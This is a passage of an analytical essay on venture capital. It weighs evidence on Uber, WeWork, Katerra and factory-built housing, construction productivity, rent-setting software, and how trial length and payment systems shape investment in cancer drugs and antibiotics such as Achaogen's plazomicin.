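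When the article came out, Uber had just reported its first operating profit, and Wansley and Weinstein doubted that the profits would last. Weinstein told Fortune (2023) that Uber had "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better". Three more years of profit have weakened the claim that the business was never viable. Uber's accumulated deficit (its total past losses minus its past profits) fell from $32.8 billion at the end of 2022 to $10.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*.

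The deficit is only a rough guide to what Uber lost on rides, because it includes tax adjustments and changes in the value of Uber's shares in other companies. A single tax benefit in 2025 was worth $4.9 billion. Uber has still recovered most of its losses on paper, but it has not yet compensated its investors for the wait.

Uber may be profitable because it now charges monopoly prices, as the classic theory of predation predicts, or because a large network is cheaper to run. Its operating profit of $1.4 billion was about 2.3% of the $59.8 billion that customers spent through Uber in that quarter, which doesn't look like a monopolist's margin. But that figure is for the whole company, and fares could still be too high in cities where Uber has few competitors.

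### What riders gained

Wansley and Weinstein concede that passengers benefited from the years of low fares. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Peter Cohen, Robert Hahn and colleagues (2016) tried to measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. At busy times Uber multiplied its fares, and the app rounded the multiplier to one decimal place, so two riders in almost identical conditions could see fares of 1.2 and 1.3 times the usual rate. Cohen and colleagues used almost 50 million observations from four American cities to compare how many riders on each side of a rounding threshold ordered a car. From this they estimated how much riders would have paid.

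"Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus: The Case of Uber" found that each dollar spent on UberX in 2015 gave riders about $1.60 in consumer surplus, and put the total for the United States at roughly $6.8 billion. Uber's worldwide operating loss that year was $1.3 billion. Even if the entire loss had subsidised American riders, subtracting it would leave them a gain of about $5.5 billion.

This is a strong reply to the idea that Uber produced nothing of value. Two of the researchers worked for Uber, but the method is careful and doesn't depend on asking people what they think of the service. The estimate is probably too high as a measure of what Uber itself added, because it captures what people do when they want a car immediately. If UberX had never existed, riders would have had years to find alternatives, and Lyft would probably have served many of them. The estimate also covers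 only riders. It leaves out the losses of taxi companies that went bankrupt and the harms described by Bracy, who says that Uber and Lyft increased traffic, took passengers from public transport and weakened protections for workers.

### WeWork and Bird

WeWork rented offices on long leases, furnished them and sublet desks for short periods. Benchmark led its Series A in 2012, although the partner responsible admitted to a colleague that he wasn't sure how the company would ever make a profit. WeWork had raised over $12 billion by 2019. It opened next to existing shared offices and undercut them. The owner of one rival, Blankspaces, had been charging $550 a month for a desk and "just scraping by", and had to cut the price to $450 and then $350. These accounts come from competitors, who had reason to complain about any cheaper rival, but WeWork's own figures, which show a loss of $1.69 billion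 in 2018, support them.

Investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion before it published those figures, and it then had to abandon its plan to list. SoftBank invested or lent over $20 billion and lost most of it. Benchmark had already sold $315.5 million of its shares, about 15 times its investment. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023. WeWork fits the theory better than Uber does, because its early investors made large profits from a company that never recovered its losses.

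The strategy of driving out rivals with investors' money can also fail early, when the rivals have investors too. Bird filled pavements with electric scooters for rent and was worth $1 billion within a year of launching. Lime, which also had venture backing, soon undercut it, and other startups followed. By its own accounts, Bird at one point lost $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Its founder sold $44 million of his shares in June 2018, but the investors who bought in that month, at a valuation of $2 billion, probably made little.

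### Challengers and monopolies

Mallaby's main defence of the industry is that venture capital funds the companies that challenge monopolies. Large technology companies sometimes copy a startup's product, and investors call the area around such a company a "kill zone" because a new business there is unlikely to survive. Mallaby says some venture investors want stricter competition law for this reason.

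Uber is a good example for his side. Many cities had limited the number of taxis by requiring a permit, or medallion, for each one, which kept fares high. Wansley and Weinstein accept that Uber effectively ended this system and that this may have been socially valuable. A bank would probably not have lent Uber money to do this, because Uber was breaking the rules it wanted to change.

A monopoly can also buy its challenger. Facebook bought Instagram, which had no revenue, for $1 billion because it saw the startup's growth as a threat. A fund can therefore profit either by building a competitor or by selling it to the company it competes with. Mallaby accepts that venture investors want to keep this option, but says the Instagram sale was the founders' idea.

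Mallaby and the critics agree on some of the facts. He calls investing by the power law "speculation on steroids". Wansley and Weinstein quote a passage from his book on how companies built on huge amounts of venture money can sell below cost and displace established firms without having better technology. Mallaby thinks the gains from backing risky ideas are worth this. As evidence he points to Europe, which had rich customers and plenty of engineers but, until recently, only one large software company, SAP. He attributes this to a lack of investors willing to take such risks. Other differences from the United States, such as the tax treatment of employees' shares, which Mallaby also mentions, could explain part of it.

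### Whether venture capital takes other companies' money

The claim that venture capital crowds out better kinds of funding is the least supported part of Bracy's argument. Almost all new American firms start without venture capital, using savings, loans or their customers' money, and a boom in ride-hailing does not stop banks from lending to other businesses. LocalData started with a grant. Bracy's favourite example, the meat-delivery company ButcherBox, raised its first money through crowdfunding and now has sales of $500 million a year.

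Bracy's argument is more persuasive for a smaller group of companies, those too risky for a bank and too modest for a venture fund. She describes Matter, a programme that invested in media startups. Its graduates could try to look like the next billion-dollar company or ask a foundation for help, with little in between. She cites an estimate from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that only 12 to 15 companies founded each year have large enough prospects to suit the venture model. Indie VC, a fund she admires, was set up to back the rest. This funding gap may well be real, but that doesn't show that venture capital caused it, since few people would have funded these companies before venture capital existed either.

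WeWork's funding made it harder for a rival, NextSpace, to raise money, which is one direct example of crowding out. NextSpace's founder, Jeremy Neuner, recalled that venture investors asked him why they should back him instead of WeWork. However, the two companies were in the same market and both wanted venture money.

Wansley and Weinstein argue more broadly that the billions spent on cheap rides and desks could have paid for advances in AI, biotechnology or renewable energy. They point out that a failed battery company at least leaves behind patents, research and trained employees, while a discounted taxi ride leaves nothing. That is a fair comparison of what the money bought, but it is much less certain that the money would otherwise have gone to batteries. Much of it came from large investors such as SoftBank, who arrived late and wanted companies that could absorb hundreds of millions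 of dollars at once. Van den Heuvel and Popp found that the main difficulty for clean-energy companies in those years was a lack of customers, and saw little sign that investors were passing up good ones. Without the ride-hailing boom, a pension fund with less money in venture capital would probably have bought more shares and bonds, and LocalData would have been no closer to finding an investor content with a $100 million company.

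## Katerra and housing startups

SoftBank, which lost most of the money it put into WeWork, also backed Katerra, the best-funded startup to try building American homes in factories. Katerra started in California in 2015, raised close to $3 billion and went bankrupt in 2021. Better Place had struggled to find buyers for its cars, but Katerra was building homes, which many American cities were short of and people would pay a great deal for.

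### Katerra's plan

Michael Marks, one of Katerra's three founders, had run the electronics manufacturer Flextronics for 13 years. He raised its revenue from $100 million to over $14 billion, largely by buying companies along its supply chain, and he meant to do the same in construction. A developer normally hires a general contractor, who takes bids from electricians, plumbers and other subcontractors and quotes a single price that includes the markups. Marks told Fortune (2017) that developers had no idea how much the "subcontractor is paying for the toilet". Katerra would act as architect, contractor and supplier, and make walls and floors in its own factories.

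*Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy*, in Architect, describes how the company's plan expanded. Katerra first tried to sell building materials, but architects kept specifying products they already knew. In 2016 it began designing its own buildings so it could choose its own products. When it couldn't buy enough mass timber (engineered wood strong enough for large buildings), it built a factory near Spokane, Washington, that raised North American capacity by half. It also wrote design software and made windows and air-conditioning systems.

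SoftBank's Vision Fund led Katerra's $865 million funding round in January 2018, according to Construction Dive, and by early 2019 investors valued the company at over $4 billion. Other backers included the electronics maker Foxconn, the venture firm DFJ and Canada's national pension fund. The Real Deal's *Inside Katerra's final days* (2021) puts SoftBank's total investment at more than $2 billion, while GlobeSt's *Katerra's Bankruptcy* (2021) cites court records that put the Vision Fund's investment at about $1.4 billion. The Vision Fund held nearly $100 billion, 500 times as much as the example fund at the start of this report, so a solid regional builder would have been of little use to it.

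Katerra bought more than 20 companies and had over 8,000 employees by the end of 2019. It built apartment blocks around Spokane and a well-regarded university building there. It also signed a non-binding agreement to build hundreds of thousands of homes in Saudi Arabia, the Vision Fund's largest backer. The company said it would finish 26 prefabricated projects by the end of 2019, but The Real Deal's *Warped lumber, failed projects* (2019) found that Katerra had failed to complete roughly a dozen jobs and could name only one that it had delivered on time.

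### A $90 million job that cost $140 million

At Katerra's first project in Spokane, the timber wall panels arrived too warped to use. Katerra had trucked wood from rainy Washington to its factory in Phoenix, where it sat in the desert heat, and then trucked the panels back.

Katerra's pricing did more damage. In 2017 its estimators priced a 554-home project in Kirkland, Washington, at close to $90 million. A former employee told The Real Deal that the actual cost was nearer $140 million, an overrun of about $90,000 per home. Katerra often guaranteed its customers a maximum price, so it paid for any overrun itself. It also discounted its estimates to show that its method was cheaper than ordinary building, before that was true.

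Builders have little room for such errors. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) estimated that American construction revenue exceeded the cost of labour, materials and capital by an average of 1.6% between 1950 and 2020. At that margin, a $90 million contract earns about $1.4 million, so a $50 million overrun cancels the profit on about 35 such contracts.

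Katerra's revenue reached roughly $1.75 billion in 2020, according to ENR's *Katerra Files for Bankruptcy, Seeks to Reorganize US Operations*, but the company lost $2.78 billion between 2018 and 2020. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission that employees in its renovations division had inflated their figures. The board had removed Marks a few months earlier.

In December 2020 Katerra raised another $200 million, mostly from SoftBank, in a deal that also cancelled a $440 million loan from Greensill Capital, a lender that SoftBank had backed. Katerra said the money would "accelerate its path to profitability". Greensill became insolvent three months later. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had been expected to invest $147 million in Katerra's Saudi business, but the deal fell through. By then Katerra was struggling to get construction bonds, which are promises by an insurer to cover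 the loss if the builder can't finish. Many customers won't sign a contract without one.

In May 2021 SoftBank refused to invest more. Katerra filed for bankruptcy in June and shut 82 projects. SoftBank lent it $35 million to wind down the American business. Katerra owed between $1.29 billion and $1.55 billion, including at least $50 million to contractors and suppliers, according to ENR's *Who May Feel Financial Pain Inflicted by Katerra's Bankruptcy*. The timber factory sold for $50 million and the assets of a newer factory in Tracy, California, for $21 million, together about 2% of what investors had put in. A former manager said in Inlander's *A year and a half after opening its Spokane Valley timber factory* that the timber plant could have thrived as a separate company, though others in the trade said too many such factories had opened for anyone to make much profit.

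### Katerra's mistakes and the industry's obstacles

Katerra was responsible for the discounts, the Phoenix factory and the rush to buy companies. The companies it bought mostly kept their own managers and methods. Daniel Hall, who studies industrial construction at ETH Zurich, told Architect that Katerra tried to own every step of building before it had a standard product to make. Its former chief architect and several other ex-employees gave similar accounts. The former employees had reason to blame management, but the bankruptcy filings also attribute most of the losses to discounts and overruns.

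Any company with the same plan would have faced other obstacles. A factory has to pay rent and wages whether or not it has orders, while an ordinary builder can stop hiring subcontractors when work dries up. Piedmont Exedra's *Factory-built housing hasn't taken off in California yet* (2026) describes how badly these fixed costs suit property development, where orders come one project at a time and disappear in a slump.

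That is a serious problem for factory builders in general, but it explains little about Katerra. The company claimed a pipeline of more than $15 billion in 2019, and American builders started more homes in 2021 than in any year since 2006. The pandemic halted some of Katerra's jobs, but the company's bigger problem was that it lost money on the work it had.

Building codes make the problem of uneven orders worse. Hawke, Aguilar and Pullen (2026) spoke with more than 65 developers, manufacturers, lenders and officials for *Potential Pathways to Scale Innovative Construction Methods in California*. California has one set of standards for factory-built homes and inspects them at the factory, but 540 local authorities still review the plans and the finished site. Manufacturers complained that local inspectors sometimes re-examine work the state has already approved. A factory also usually has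 to wait for a permit tied to a particular plot of land, so it can't build apartments in advance when orders are slow.

Impatient investors can't be the whole explanation, because the US government also failed to move housing construction into factories. In 1971 the housing secretary, George Romney, predicted that factories would account for two-thirds of American housing construction within a decade. His programme, Operation Breakthrough, paid for nine factories but ran out of money within five years. Sweden, however, now does nearly half of its residential construction in factories, so the method can work.

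### Why builders have not become more productive

Marks was right that construction is inefficient. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that the average American construction worker added about 40% less value in 2020 than in 1970. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond puts the drop at more than 30%. Output per worker in manufacturing rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

Part of the measured decline in construction productivity could be a measurement error. Economists compare output across years by dividing spending by a price index, and if the construction index misses improvements in quality, builders look less productive than they are. When Goolsbee and Syverson used general inflation instead of the construction index, the decline disappeared, so they counted houses to avoid relying on a price index. Workers who build single-family homes completed 2.63 each per year in the early 1990s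 and 2.35 in the late 2010s. New houses had become larger, but floor space per worker still rose only about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the growth rate of output per worker in the whole economy.

They also looked for a shortage of investment and didn't find one. The construction industry's capital stock grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy, and that growth did not slow when productivity began to fall. This is strong evidence that builders were not short of equipment in general, but weaker evidence that new methods had enough funding, because an industry can buy plenty of excavators and still have nobody willing to pay for an experimental factory.

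In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2023), D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues blame land-use rules. They found that the number of homes built per construction worker was flat from 1900 until the 1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell as local controls on building spread. The best-known builder of the period of rising productivity was Levitt & Sons, which bought 1,400 acres of farmland on Long Island in 1947. It split construction into 26 steps and moved a separate crew for each step from one nearly identical house to the next. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day, selling them for an average of $7,990 and making about $1,000 on each. Levitt needed thousands of adjoining plots to run this outdoor assembly line.

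In their model, a large project is less likely to get permission than a small one, so builders propose smaller projects. It is harder for a manager to supervise a hundred sites with two houses each than two sites with a hundred houses each, so building firms stay small too. Small firms have less reason to invest in better methods because they would use them on fewer homes.

Their data fit most of this account. About two-fifths of the people who build new single-family homes work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% of manufacturing workers. The share of new single-family homes supplied by the largest 1% of projects fell from 37% in 1950–51 to 24% in 2018–19. Larger firms also build far more homes per worker.

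| Employees in the firm | Homes built per worker, compared with the smallest firms |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1 |
| 20–99 | 1.45 |
| 100–499 | almost 2 |
| 500 or more | over 4 |

Efficient builders tend to grow, so firm size cannot be the cause of the whole gap. D'Amico and colleagues assume that half the gap is due to size. On that assumption, American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers.

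The direct evidence on regulation shows smaller effects. Revenue per construction worker is about 5% lower in a city with rules like San Francisco's than in one with rules like Atlanta's. That is modest beside the 30% or 40% fall in construction productivity since 1970, although rules may have tightened everywhere over that time. Productivity also fell in 16 of the 29 rich countries that Goolsbee and Syverson compared between 1996 and 2019, so something besides American zoning is probably involved.

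Still, land-use rules help to explain why a housing factory struggles to get enough orders. Katerra said its Tracy plant would produce 12,500 apartments a year. One local project waiting to start had 264, so the plant would have needed about 47 projects of that size every year, each with its own site and approval. Edward Glaeser, one of D'Amico's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that "land-use regulation stops us from building a mass-produced home".

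### Veev and Reframe

In 2021 Amit Haller, the chief executive of Veev, told Construction Dive that companies which thought they were "slightly smarter than Katerra" would fail. Veev made prefabricated homes in California and had just raised more than $100 million. It closed in late 2023, after interest rates rose and a planned funding round collapsed, and the homebuilder Lennar later bought its assets. Katerra kept raising money until its losses were too large to hide, whereas Veev was more like Project A, the hypothetical company that needed a second round when investors had become wary. More money would have kept Veev open for longer, but nobody knows whether its homes would ever have been cheap enough to pay investors back.

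Reframe Systems, which uses robots to build homes in Massachusetts, is still operating. Adams (2026), in *Robotic Housing Manufacturer Chooses Mass. for Growth*, reports that it has raised $40 million in new venture capital and leased 115,000 square feet in Billerica. Katerra lost $40 million about every 16 days between 2018 and 2020, and its Phoenix factory alone was 200,000 square feet. Starting small gives Reframe time to correct mistakes before they become expensive. But growth funded by investors does not yet prove that the business works, and Reframe has not been through a housing slump at its new size.

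Small factories can fail too. Pallet, also in Washington state, made micro-shelters that cities could put up quickly for homeless people. *Pallet shuts down after nine years of taking on homelessness* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the company is closing. The comparison is loose because Pallet's shelters were not permanent homes.

### What kind of money was missing

Hawke and colleagues found that people in the industry mostly wanted financial help of a kind venture funds don't provide. They wanted the state to bond factories and guarantee part of the loans on the homes they make. Few supported having California put seed money into new factories before it had changed other rules. Banks normally release a construction loan in stages as a building goes up, but manufacturers want a large deposit months before anything arrives on site. JPMorganChase also lists this mismatch among the barriers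 to building in factories. One investor called money "the Achilles' heel of the modular industry" and said that billions of dollars of proposed projects had never found financing.

The people asking for guarantees would benefit from them, so their list deserves some suspicion, but it fits Katerra's history. Katerra had more equity than any rival, and in its last months it needed an insurer's confidence, which equity investors could not supply.

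Even a successful factory would lower prices by less than its advocates often suggest. Ben Metcalf, who runs the Terner Center, the Berkeley housing research group that published Hawke's report, told California legislators that factories could cut the cost of labour, materials and equipment by 10% to 25% under the right conditions. Those costs make up about 60% of the total for a new apartment, so the saving would be 6% to 15% of the total cost, or $27,000 to $67,500 on a $450,000 apartment. That could be enough for many projects that now narrowly fail to cover their costs. But D'Amico and colleagues point out that differences in construction costs explain only a small part of the differences in home prices between American cities.

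### Startups that trade or manage existing homes

Software companies can sell to the owners of existing homes without a factory, a building permit or a bond. Opendoor, which SoftBank also funded (Houston 2021, *Construction startup Katerra files for bankruptcy*), makes cash offers for houses online, which spares sellers months of viewings and uncertainty, and then resells the houses. The economist Greg Buchak and three co-authors found that instant buyers like Opendoor earned a spread of about 5% between buying and selling prices. On a $400,000 house that is $20,000, which has to cover repairs, interest and staff.

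Buchak and his co-authors also explain why the business is hard to expand. An algorithm can price a standard suburban house fairly well, but it misses problems the owner knows about, such as a damp basement, and owners of overvalued houses are the most eager to accept its offers. Instant buyers therefore stick to houses that are easy to value and quick to sell, whose owners need the service least. Opendoor makes selling more convenient for some people, but it resells existing houses and doesn't build new ones.

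Catherine Bracy argues that such property startups make the housing crisis worse. The evidence is strongest for software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the largest supplier, RealPage, in 2024, arguing that it let competing landlords share private data and avoid undercutting one another. RealPage agreed to limits on its use of such data in a proposed settlement in 2025, without admitting wrongdoing. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through such software raised rents by about $25 a month in the affected apartments. President Biden's economic advisers estimated the increase at about $70.

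Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings using the software cut their rents faster than others in a downturn, as landlords with good information would. The harm looks real, but it accounts for a small part of high rents. In the San Francisco and San Jose areas, where the median rent is about $3,000 a month, even $70 is a little over 2% of that.

RealPage is also a poor example of what venture capital does. It was a listed company for a decade until Thoma Bravo, a private equity firm, bought it in 2021. Buyout firms don't need one company in twenty to become enormous, as venture funds do. Many of the tenant-screening reports that landlords buy come from TransUnion, a listed credit bureau, which agreed in 2023 to pay $15 million to settle federal charges over errors in them. Such errors can keep a family from getting an apartment, but they don't change how many apartments there are. Bracy's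 complaint about these products may be fair, but most of it is about their owners' incentives in general, not the power law.

### How much of the money adds homes

Funding totals for property and construction startups don't show this difference. By late 2021, construction technology companies had raised more than $2 billion for the year, over twice the 2020 total, according to Construction Dive. Veev's $100 million was about 5% of that, which is a minimum for home factories because it leaves some of them out. Other large rounds went to Built Technologies, which manages construction loans, and DroneDeploy, which surveys sites from the air. Reframe's $40 million in 2026 went directly into making homes, but factories still supply less than 5% of new homes in California by some estimates.

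Tools that speed up design and permits fall somewhere in between, because they can help more homes get built but don't build any. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California arranged for the city and county to use AI software from a company called Archistar to check rebuilding plans against local codes. This should help homeowners who only need to know whether a plan meets the rules, but it is less useful to a developer whose neighbours object to the building itself. Any saving is also limited to the roughly 40% of a project's cost that isn't construction, much of which is land, fees and interest.

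Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar diagnosis in his April 2020 essay "It's Time to Build". He complained that American cities couldn't build enough housing and doubted that money was the obstacle, since the government had just found $2 trillion for pandemic relief. He blamed a lack of will, and established interests that use regulation to keep newcomers out. In 2022 his firm invested about $350 million in Flow, a rental housing company started by WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, who had already bought more than 3,000 apartments in southern cities. Flow promised tenants better service and a stronger sense of community, and began mostly with existing buildings. The same year, Andreessen and his wife wrote to their town, Atherton, California, to object to a plan that would have allowed apartment buildings there.

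## Cancer drugs, antibiotics and medical AI

Drug startups also need official permission to sell their products, and it takes far longer to get than a building permit. A new drug spends years in trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether doctors may prescribe it, and most drugs fail before then. Yet medical companies kept their share of venture money as investors moved from hardware to software. The approval process is slow and costly, but investors can use its results at fixed points to decide whether to continue.

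### Why trials make drugs easier to fund

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. The figures below are the FDA's, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Phase | People in the trial | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
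| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

A hypothetical drug costs $10 million, $30 million and $150 million to take through its three trial phases, and will be worth $2 billion if it passes them all. It has a 30% chance of passing Phase 3 if it gets there, but only about a 7% chance of passing all three phases. An investor who paid the full $190 million at the start would lose $51 million on average. An investor who paid for each phase only after the drug passed the previous one would spend $66 million on average and gain $73 million. This calculation ignores the years of waiting, which would reduce the gain.

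The investor doesn't have to pay for Phase 3. Once the drug has passed Phase 2, it has a 30% chance of being worth $2 billion, so after subtracting the cost of Phase 3, a large drug company could pay up to $450 million for the startup. By then the startup has spent $40 million and sold nothing. The buyer can judge the price fairly well because it can count the patients, and American insurers usually pay for approved drugs at prices close to those of similar treatments. Clean-energy hardware startups needed only a little more capital than biotechnology companies, but no trial could show a buyer that customers would pay for their products.

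### Companies that investors start themselves

Lerner and Nanda describe how some funds that specialise in drugs, including Third Rock Ventures and Flagship Pioneering, now develop ideas in-house and build companies around them instead of waiting for founders to approach them. Much of the founding team comes from the fund's own staff, so the investors know more about the people and the science than they would from a pitch. They can also start with the approach they think is most promising, even if no founder has proposed it.

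Flagship set up Moderna this way in 2010. Moderna had no product on sale when it listed on the stock market in 2018. Its first was the Covid vaccine that the FDA authorised in December 2020. A ten-year fund would have struggled to wait that long, but the listing let early investors sell before anyone knew whether the technology would produce a useful medicine. The world would probably have had a vaccine of the same type without Flagship, because the FDA had authorised one from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech a week earlier, but Moderna provided a second supply when doses were scarce.

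The drawback is that investors may find it hard to give up on a company they invented. Lerner and Nanda note that the usual distance between a fund and the founders it backs helps prevent the entrenchment sometimes seen in corporate laboratories. As an example from outside the venture industry, they cite Boston University, which put a third of its endowment into Seragen, a biotechnology company founded by its own faculty, and eventually sold the stake for a tiny fraction of what it had paid.

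### Why companies prefer the sickest patients

Rewarding investors for quick, clear results also makes some diseases more attractive to them than others. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied this in cancer, where a company usually has to show that patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would die within a year, but it may take more than a decade if most would survive that long.

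They compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, took three years and found that a new drug added 3.9 months of life. The other enrolled men whose cancer had not spread, and took 18 years. Cougar Biotechnology, a small company, paid for the short trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one. Johnson & Johnson bought Cougar for about $1 billion in 2009, two years before the FDA approved the drug. The comparison exaggerates the effect of time a little, because the long trial tested existing treatments, from which a company would have earned less even if the trial had been short.

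Long trials also use up patent time. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies nearly always file before testing on people. In Budish and colleagues' model, a company earns monopoly profits only until the patent expires, while society benefits from the drug until something better replaces it. If each year's benefit counts for 5% less than the previous year's, the monopoly covers a share of the drug's useful life equal to 1 − 0.95^(20 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years in trials. The share is 58% after a three-year trial and 10% after an 18-year trial. It falls further if companies are also more impatient than society.

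To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues counted the clinical trials open to patients with each type and stage of cancer between 1973 and 2011. They used the five-year survival rate as a guide to how long a trial would take. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom lived for five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom lived that long. More than 17,000 trials enrolled people whose cancer had come back, but fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the years of life that patients lose at each stage made little difference.

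Early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients with advanced cancer might be willing to pay more. Leukaemias and lymphomas offer a way to check, because the FDA lets companies test drugs for them by measuring blood cells, a "surrogate endpoint" that responds long before anyone can compare deaths. These blood cancers had more than twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number did not fall as survival improved. Among the deadliest cancers, for which trials are short anyway, blood cancers did not clearly have more trials. If they were just easier to study, they should have had more trials there too.

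This shows that long trials discourage research, but governments also prefer quick answers, so Budish and colleagues compared public and private trials. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. Public agencies may have been deliberately filling a gap left by companies. That would make the size of the difference hard to interpret, but companies would still have left the gap.

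All six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. The FDA approved tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer based on a publicly funded trial. Vaccines against cervical cancer reached the market because their makers could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes it, instead of waiting decades for the cancers to appear.

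Budish and colleagues also used the progress against blood cancers to estimate how much survival would have improved for other cancers if their trials had been as short. On average, five-year survival for those cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher in 2003, or about 1.07 extra years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed that year, this adds up to 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year, with a plausible range from $7 billion to $172 billion.

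Budish and colleagues note that shorter trials would help patients even if companies had no bias, so the figure for this loss includes the general benefit of faster answers. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Underinvestment in Long-Term Cancer Research* instead attributes the whole loss to a lack of investment in long-term drugs.

In *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, the statistical consultant Chris Barker argues that the trial registry they used is an unrepresentative part of the larger federal one, to which companies must report by law. This is a good reason to be cautious about the comparison of public and private trials, especially as about half the trials had no recorded sponsor. But Barker's own count from the larger registry supports the basic pattern, since only 2.3% of industry-sponsored cancer trials were for prevention and about 90% were for treatment.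 More recently, *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that industry funded 75% of the trials it examined, and that two-thirds of the trials were in patients whom doctors did not expect to cure.

Wider use of surrogate endpoints risks letting useless drugs through if the surrogates are poor. According to *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals*, a follow-up of 23 cancer drugs that regulators had approved on surrogate endpoints between 2008 and 2012 found that only five lengthened patients' lives. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* adds that proving a surrogate reliable takes many trials of its own. No single company has much reason to pay for them, because its competitors could then use the same measure. The best precedent is the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades.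 It identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as causes of heart disease, and drug companies could then test statins by measuring cholesterol.

Budish and colleagues also suggest starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale, or giving public money to projects with long trials. They could not tell how much of the bias comes from patents and how much from impatience, and patent reform would correct only the part that comes from patents. Their study covers companies of every kind, but a venture fund is even less able to wait for an 18-year trial than a large drug company, because it has to sell its shares within about ten years. A fund backing a cancer startup will therefore tend to prefer a drug that adds a few months at the end of life to one that might prevent the disease.

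### Achaogen's antibiotic

Antibiotics don't need long trials, since an infection usually clears up or gets worse within days. Bacteria are becoming resistant to older drugs, so doctors badly need new ones. Achaogen, a company in South San Francisco, spent 15 years developing plazomicin, an antibiotic that kills some of the most resistant bacteria. The FDA approved it in June 2018, and ten months later Achaogen filed for bankruptcy.

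*Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*, by Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, analyses Achaogen's published accounts. The company raised $770 million, with 71% from private investors, 26% from government grants and 3% from charities. Venture funds put in about $117 million before it went public in 2014. Its 2018 sales of plazomicin, an antibiotic, were $0.8 million.

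At the launch price of $4,955, that is about 160 courses of treatment. A 2014 forecast for investors had put US sales after approval at $63 million, based on a price of up to about $9,750. Running the company cost over $60 million a year, even without further marketing or trials, so Achaogen needed to sell more than 12,000 courses a year to cover its costs.

The first obstacle was that doctors try to use a new antibiotic as little as possible, because bacteria become resistant more slowly if they are seldom exposed to it. Plazomicin was therefore best kept for patients whom nothing else could help, and Achaogen itself estimated that fewer than 100,000 Americans a year had infections with the most resistant bacteria. Most companies sell a new drug as widely as they can while the patent lasts, but doing this with an antibiotic would shorten its useful life.

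The payment system for American hospitals made matters worse. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, mostly gives a hospital a single sum for each patient's stay, whatever drugs it uses. Plazomicin cost $945 a day and colistin, an old antibiotic, cost $56, so a hospital that chose plazomicin had to absorb most of the difference. Medicare offered an extra payment for new technology, but it covered only part of the cost.

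Achaogen also had problems of its own. It had hoped to sell plazomicin for several kinds of severe infection, but it enrolled too few patients in the trial meant to support this. So the FDA approved the drug only for complicated urinary infections, when patients had few or no other treatment options. Plazomicin can damage the kidneys and hearing, so doctors have to monitor its level in the blood. Some critics thought the market had worked properly, because Achaogen had not shown that the drug was much better than existing ones.

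Other companies also did badly, which weakens that argument. According to Wells and colleagues, every small company behind an antibacterial drug that the FDA had approved since 2010 went bankrupt or was sold at a loss. Large drug companies, which might have bought Achaogen as they buy cancer startups, were leaving the field. Achaogen's bankruptcy then frightened investors away from other antibiotic developers, so even companies with better drugs found it harder to raise money.

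The Indian drugmaker Cipla paid $4.65 million upfront at auction for the rights to plazomicin outside China. Government grants had helped to produce an approved drug, but it is still hard to obtain in most countries, and by early 2024 American hospitals could order it only through specialist distributors.

### Paying for a drug that stays on the shelf

Most early help for antibiotic companies lowered the cost of research or lengthened their monopolies. Congress had offered an extra five years without competition from generic drugs, which was worth little to Achaogen when hospitals were buying less than $1 million of its product. Health systems could instead pay for an antibiotic whether or not they need it that year, as towns pay for a fire station.

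In 2022, England's National Health Service began paying a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, however much of them its doctors use. Each company promises to supply its drug and earns nothing extra by selling more. Sweden guarantees a minimum income to companies that keep certain antibiotics available, and Japan and Canada have started or proposed schemes of their own.

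Wells and colleagues say that these schemes seem to be improving access to the drugs they include. The English contracts are a weaker test of whether subscriptions would save a startup, because they went to Pfizer and the Japanese drugmaker Shionogi, which also sell other products. At 2022 exchange rates, £10 million would have covered about a fifth of Achaogen's yearly running costs, so a startup would need several countries to pay, above all the United States. The PASTEUR Act, a bill to set up American subscriptions, had not passed when Wells and colleagues wrote in 2024.

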